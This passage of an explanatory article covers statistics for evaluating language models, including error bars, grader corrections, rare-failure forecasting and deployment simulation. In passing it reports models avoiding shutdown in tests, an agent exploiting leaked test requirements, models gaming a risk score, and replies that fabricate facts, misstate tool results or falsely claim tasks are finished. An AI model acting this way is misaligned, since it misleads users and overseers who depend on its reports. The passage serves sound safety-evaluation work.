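The logarithm lets the right-hand side take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. The method is "mixed" because it treats each language model's ability as a fixed number but each question's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. The analyst fits the abilities, the difficulties and the width of the curve to all the results at once. Averaging *p* over the whole curve, instead of over the test's questions, then estimates generalized accuracy.

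The researchers tried this on 22 leading language models, using the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One may therefore really be better on the GPQA-Diamond questions even though there isn't good evidence that it is better at science questions of that kind.

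The method also shows which pattern of failure produced an average score. A group of models scored about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task than in the logic task, but their results varied more from question to question. This makes them closer to Model A on the table problems and closer to Model B on the logic problems.

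The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve. NIST points out that analysts can check some of them against the data. When a test informs a high-stakes decision, it would be sensible to report the simple interval as well, since it relies on fewer assumptions.

### Related questions

The usual formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. These questions provide less information than 16 questions about different passages.

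Statisticians deal with this by calculating a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. If the model tends to get both right or both wrong, the term is positive and the standard error grows. Miller compared the two calculations on results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
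| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points |

On DROP, the correct confidence interval is three times as wide as the usual one, so the 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions.

When all groups have the same size *m*, a simpler rule gives the factor by which the standard error grows:

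√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between results on questions from the same group. It is 0 when the grouping makes no difference and 1 when the model always gets the same result throughout a group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the rule on maths problems made from templates, in which only details such as names and numbers change. For a small maths model, *ρ* was 0.74. For a test with ten variants of each of ten templates, the rule therefore multiplies the usual standard error by 2.77, raising it from about 3.4 points to 9.4. When Qiu drew many such tests, the measured spread of their scores was 9.2 points.

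On these 100-question tests, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates from the same test raised that to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. Qiu got closer to 95% by estimating *ρ* from other questions beforehand.

The effect isn't always so large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, *ρ* was typically only 0.03 to 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects, instead of at random from the whole set, raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Still, a medical test with 50 questions on each of 20 patient records is likely to be much less precise than a test with 1,000 unrelated questions.

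### Comparing two models

Developers often need to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. If the two versions answered different questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. If they answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise, because hard questions lower both scores and the effect cancels out in the difference.

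Suppose the old version gets 348 of 400 questions right, or 87%, and the new one gets 360, or 90%. With the unpaired formula, the difference is 3 points plus or minus 4.4, so the new version could even be worse. A paired analysis compares the two versions on each question. Say the new version corrects 20 of the old version's mistakes, makes 8 new ones and has the same result on the other 372. The differences are then +1, −1 and 0 respectively, with a variance of about 0.069. The standard error is √(0.069 / 400) = 0.013, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement.

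Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than with a single score. Wang compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that, after pairing cancels out the shared difficulty of the questions, most of the remaining variance is usually between runs. For two typical models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when each model is analysed separately. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding, which concerns the interval around one model's score.

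Developers can also work out in advance how many questions they need. Miller's formula for a paired test with *K* runs per question is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₂²/*K*) / *δ*²

Here, *δ* is the difference the developer wants to detect. The variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success is *ω*², and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the two models' variances between runs. Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*.

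If *ω*² = 1/9 and there is no variance between runs, as Miller assumes, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 points. If each model also has a variance between runs of 1/6, it needs about 3,900 questions with one run each, or about 1,260 with ten. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes nine times as many questions as detecting 3, or about 8,700 even with no variance between runs. A change of 1 point would be serious in prescribing, and a few hundred questions are unlikely to reveal it.

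Fewer questions are enough when the two models rarely disagree. In the example with 28 disagreements in 400 questions, the formula gives about 600 questions. Developers who have results from earlier versions can use them to estimate the disagreement rate.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

The usual interval is least reliable on small specialist tests with very few errors, which is where high-stakes users need it most. The formula uses the model's true accuracy, which nobody knows, so testers substitute the observed score. If the model happened to score above its true accuracy, *p*(1 − *p*) is too small and the interval is too narrow. If every answer is right, the interval has zero width, which is the flaw Milletarì and Kundu warn about.

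Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tens of thousands of tests with known true accuracies. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the bell curve for large samples.) With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true accuracies from 0 to 100%, and the shortfall is much larger near the ends. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰). When that happens, the usual interval excludes 99%, so it contains the true value at most 63% of the time.

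Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For every possible true accuracy, it asks whether the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error for that accuracy and not for the observed one. The interval contains all the values that pass. With *z* = 1.96 and an observed score *s*, its ends are:

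(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 360 of 400 | 87.1% to 92.9% | 86.7% to 92.6% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |

The usual interval and the Wilson interval are nearly the same on the large test. But with 98 right answers out of 100, the usual interval includes impossible scores above 100%, and its upper limit for the error rate is 4.7%, compared with 7% for the Wilson interval.

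A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test is nearly the same for a score of 98 out of 100. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods in more complicated cases. On small tests of related questions, the clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups came close to 95% coverage. They agree with Miller that the usual formula works well with thousands of questions, but see no reason to use it when the alternatives are as good on large tests and better on small ones.

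### When the grader makes mistakes

All these intervals assume that the grader is right about every answer. Developers often use a language model as the grader because human experts are slow and expensive. Such a grader passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones. Making the test longer reduces the chance error in the score, but not the error from these grading mistakes.

Two numbers describe the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as errors, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The observed error rate is a mixture of real errors that the grader caught and right answers that it marked by mistake:

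observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity marks 5% of a model's answers as errors. The true error rate is then (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. Counts for 10,000 answers show why it is so much lower:

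| | Marked as errors | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 207 | 23 | 230 |
| Right answers | 293 | 9,477 | 9,770 |
| All answers | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The grader rarely marks a right answer wrong, but there are so many right answers that most of the 500 answers it marks wrong are false alarms. The usual interval around the observed error rate would run from 4.6% to 5.4%, which is narrow but far from the true rate. If many answers are wrong, the bias can go the other way, because the errors the grader misses can outnumber its false alarms and make the model look better than it is.

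#### Intervals for a corrected rate

Testers have to estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people check a sample of the graded answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They work with accuracy instead of the error rate, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their formulas.

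Suppose people have checked 200 wrong answers, of which the grader caught 180, and 200 right ones, of which it passed 194. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for the true error rate in the example runs from 0 to 4.6%. Having the grader mark a million more answers would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, the share of right answers the grader passes. Checking 2,000 right answers by hand instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 3.3%. When errors are rare, testers should use most of their human checks on right answers. In this case, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the checks gives about ten right answers for every wrong one.

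Prediction-powered inference instead corrects the overall error rate directly. People check a random sample of the model's answers, and the tester subtracts the grader's average mistake there from the grader's error rate for the whole test. If the grader marked 5% of the sample as errors and people found 2.3%, the tester subtracts 2.7 percentage points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this gives narrower intervals than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

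The two methods fail in different circumstances. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true error rate in the human-checked sample differs from the rate in the test, for instance because the sample came from an older, weaker model. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works then, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

A grader's sensitivity and specificity may differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to grade two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one set of human-checked answers for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The correction increased the error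 because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference, with separate checks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

A grader's accuracy can also vary within one test. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a grader agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 answers, but its false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on how the prompt was set up. The groups were small, so chance may explain part of that range. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and reports that sharing the use of a model as grader is a better predictor of similar results than being meant to measure the same concept. Scores on these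 benchmarks therefore probably reflect the grader's preferences to some extent.

The safest approach is to have people check a fresh random sample of answers from the same model in the same use. When errors are rare, the grader may then add little. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader with unlimited answers to grade gives a more precise estimate than the human checks alone. By their formula, a grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity helps only if the true error rate is between about 6% and 94%, and even one with 99% for both helps only above about 1%. A hospital that needs to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand can't rely on the grader's count, though it could still use the grader to find suspicious answers for pharmacists to examine.

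### What no error bar covers

A confidence interval describes only how much a score would vary if the tester drew more questions in the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually explicit that its intervals cover the choice of test tasks but not systematic grading errors or the differences that retraining the same model would produce.

The largest uncertainty that the interval omits is often the difference between the test and real use. If a hospital tests a model on 400 exam questions, the interval of 87% to 93% applies only to exam questions. Patients' requests may be vaguer, leave out an important drug or involve three illnesses at once. As in the earlier example with two tasks, a different mix of work can change the error rate greatly, and the interval does not account for that. More exam questions would narrow the interval without showing how well the model handles patients'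 requests. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST by Princeton scholars, cites a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in practice than on benchmarks.

Test answers that have leaked into a model's training data cause a different kind of error. They can inflate the score, because the model can recall them without being able to solve similar problems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy dropped by up to 8% on a newly written version of a well-known school maths test. It also warns that agents with web access can find the answers during a test, even if the questions weren't in the model's training data.

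Leaks seem to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that auditors found one agent stating hidden test requirements it had never been given in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model got 360 of 400 questions right and 40 of those had leaked, its score would fall from 90% to 80%. The lower score is a cautious estimate, since the model might have solved some of the 40 anyway, but only if all the leaks have been found.

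Rewording test questions doesn't reliably reveal whether a model was trained on them. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately trained four models on some test questions. Their scores on those questions rose by 25 points relative to questions they had not seen, and still rose by 19 points when the questions were reworded. A tester comparing scores on the original and reworded questions would have detected only 6 of those 25 points.

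Keeping the questions secret works better. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers and other experts can contribute their own test sets, and NIST will run leading models on them. A group of hospitals could in principle supply recent cases of the kind their doctors handle, which would reduce the risk of leaks and make the test more like real use.

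## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use, because the test may have been too short to catch one. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero in this case, so testers need another way to estimate how high the error rate could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has an error rate of *p*, and a tester runs it on *n* independent prompts. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

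(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This formula is the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
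| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A developer needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Even at that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail ten times a day.

A model that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 runs. With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 474,000 runs to show that the error rate is within the limit.

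The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A tester could reach 300,000 runs by giving a model 1,000 prompts 300 times each. But if the model always fails on certain prompts, as Model A does in the earlier example, the test amounts to only 1,000 trials and the upper bound is 1 in 333.

Checking 300,000 answers would also take pharmacists 5,000 hours at one minute each. An automatic grader is faster, but one with 99% specificity would mark about 3,000 correct answers as errors, which people would then have to review. If the grader catches only half of the real errors, the upper bound on the error rate doubles.

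### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

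In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for such a requirement. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years on average.

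Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a clean test says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it work for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will work for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of failing before it has run for as long again. The same reasoning applies to separate runs of a language model. After 300,000 runs without a failure, there is a 50% chance of a failure in the next 300,000. A service with a million uses a day would reach that number in about seven hours.

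Engineers often have good reasons for their opinions about a system before they test it, such as the developer's long record of reliable products. But if ten earlier products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure the similarity of two programs. Similarity is probably at least as hard to establish for language models, since developers change the training data and methods from one model to the next.

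A system's design can also provide evidence that failures will be rare. Engineers can build a bridge to carry several times its expected load, which gives them good reason to trust it under normal traffic. Software has no such margin because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, not under excessive stress. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the real world. For a language model that advises patients, nobody has an exact specification of a right answer.

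Redundancy can reduce failures, but less than it would if the redundant parts failed independently. Suppose a system runs three separately written versions of a program and uses the majority result. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. Proving that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as proving that the whole system is reliable. Language models have the same problem. For example, 15 of 18 models failed the spatial reasoning prompt.

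Developers can fix each failure they find, but the returns diminish because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester restarts the count of failure-free runs after each fix.

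Combining all this evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they found that their basic message still held. They also clarified that they had not set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, as some readers had thought. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation and the checking of results were correct. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is somewhat more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one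 meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Butler and Finelli's figures include an exception that matters for language models. If a system makes only one decision a day and testers can try ten a second, a test that would otherwise take a million years takes 1.3 years. Prescription renewals are also separate decisions, and a developer can run thousands of them at once. Testing for an error rate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore feasible, though expensive. Testing for a rate of one in a billion is still infeasible because it would take three billion error-free runs, each with a checked answer.

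The alternative is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to achieve a lower rate. In a hospital, a simple program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit could play a similar role.

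### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts all successful runs equally, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use this difference to predict failures that have not yet happened. Their method has four steps.

The estimate starts with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces a given unwanted behaviour in one run. A tester can estimate it by running the prompt many times. For one particular unwanted answer, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens, which takes much less computation and works even if the model never produces the answer in testing. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 80%, the model will give it in 0.4% of runs.

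The next step is to convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

| Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 100 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10 | −0.83 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.37 |

The tester then takes the ten highest scores and records what share of prompts reached each one. Among 900 prompts, about 1 in 900 reached the highest score and about 1 in 90 reached the tenth highest. Plotted against the score, the logarithm of this share should fall roughly along a straight line:

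ln(share of prompts above the score) ≈ *a* × score + *b*

The tester chooses *a* and *b* to fit the ten points as closely as possible. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, gives a reason to expect a line. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues have some theoretical reasons to expect this pattern, but it remains an assumption.

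Finally, the tester extends the line to a larger number of prompts. The score that one prompt in *n* will exceed is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Suppose the line gives a score of −2.2 for 1 prompt in 90 and −1.9 for 1 in 900. Each tenfold increase adds 0.3, so the forecast for 1 in 90,000 is −1.3. A score of −1.9 means the worst of 900 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and −1.3 means the worst of 90,000 has about a 2.5% chance.

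Evaluators can use the same line to forecast the chance of at least one failure among all the prompts, which may be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had not learned to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which are now old models. They then used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets.

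Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all set sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of those.

The researchers compared the method with a simpler one, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The log-normal method underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores, and was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The new method is clearly better, but underestimating about a third of the time is still a lot for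 a safety test.

Most of these forecasts estimated the chance of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, where the average error was 5 points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

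Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of a popular service. The larger prompt sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, while a service may receive billions of prompts. Current models also write out reasoning that varies from run to run, so multiplying the token probabilities of one answer no longer gives its overall probability. Testers have to estimate it from repeated runs instead.

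### Where the forecasts break down

A later test on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic was much less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method to forecast the highest probability, among the prompts in a set, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven open models they tested from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. At the set size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

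This was a harsh test, since the forecasts used only 44 prompts and the authors reported the worst set size for each model. With 5,000 prompts and other measures, such as reply length, the forecasts were more often too high. The method's errors therefore depend heavily on what the tester measures.

Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed the causes of the errors. One is chance, because ten points don't fix the slope of a line very precisely, and a small error in the slope grows as the line is extended. With ten points, this tends to make forecasts too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated less than half the time. Another is that the true pattern may be a curve. More prompts help with the first problem, but a tester still can't see how the curve continues beyond the data.

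A more serious problem arises when a test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts cannot be used to predict the attacks' scores. Similarly, if a hospital's test includes no patients with a rare metabolic disease, no statistical method can forecast how the model would treat them.

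The forecasts also assume that future prompts will be like those in the test, only more numerous. Users may find new uses for a model, and attackers will change their prompts when the old ones stop working. When Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts from only the mildest kind of attack and checked them against other kinds, the squared error more than quadrupled.

One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. The version that changes the model least reduced the squared error by a factor of three to four. The idea is promising, but the model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the first attempts on real prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks.

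### Better measurements of rare failures

Other researchers have worked on measuring elicitation probabilities with less computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable token, but it complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

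Their solution is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal computations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sample from that version and multiply each harmful answer by a correction:

weight = probability of the answer in the original model / probability in the unsafe version

For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer in 10% of runs and the original gives it once in 100,000. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0001. In 500 runs, the unsafe version gives the answer about 50 times. The weights add up to 0.005, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100,000. Running the original 500 times would probably have produced no occurrences. In the reported tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, though it requires access to the model's internals.

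Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one harmful request, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The researchers then used some of the reworded requests to forecast the risk of the rest, and the forecasts were good. But this was an easy test, because the random split put versions of the same requests in both sets, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

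*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Its method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. A tester might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, create variations of them, and keep the most extreme tenth again. After five rounds, the remaining prompts represent about 1 in 100,000 of the original population. The paper uses as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure, not from users, so the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't show how often the behaviour would occur in practice.

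All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. A tester who forecasts how often an agent gives wrong doses won't learn whether it also opens the wrong patient's file. Even 300,000 clean runs bound the rate of only those errors the grader checked for. Real conversations may contain problems that nobody thought to list, but Eshra and colleagues note that tests that replay these conversations become imprecise when failures are very rare.

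## Forecasting error rates by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can test a new model before release by replaying old conversations through it and counting the failures. Because the conversations are real, the company doesn't have to guess what people will ask. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

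### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Software first removes identifying details from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. The researchers then pick user messages at random and delete everything after each one, including GPT-5.2's reply. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply in its place.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, write grading instructions for each kind and then freeze the instructions. A grader, in this study GPT-5 Thinking, checks every new reply against them, and the share it flags is the forecast. If the company releases the model, the researchers use the same grader and instructions to check real replies, and compare the two rates.

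The study tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. All were rare, with real rates for GPT-5.4 between about 2 and 322 per 100,000 replies.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were released. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

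### Predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI's existing tests use hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes. In 13 of these comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

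With only 13 cases, the Wilson interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 67% to 99%. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any of the hard prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Still, whenever the two methods disagreed, the simulation was right.

A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts were right 16 times, a much smaller advantage.

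### Predicting the rate itself

The simulation can estimate how often a behaviour will occur in normal use, which hard prompts can't do directly because testers chose them for being hard. Its forecasts were usually fairly close. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 pairs of behaviours and models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

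That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any method that gets the order roughly right will score well. The simplest such method is to assume that the rates will stay the same. Calculations from the published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation with the real rates of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Both methods were off by a factor of about 1.5 for the median behaviour.

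The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is also the forecast of no change.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
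| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, then

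loss = −(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

The simulation had the lower (better) loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. To check for chance, the researchers swapped the two methods' results in every possible combination of behaviours. The simulation did at least as well as in the actual results in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no sign that it is better overall.

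This score depends largely on a few common behaviours. The simulation correctly forecast a large rise in false claims about tools but wrongly forecast a large fall in fabricated facts, and the effects of these two forecasts on the score almost cancel out. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

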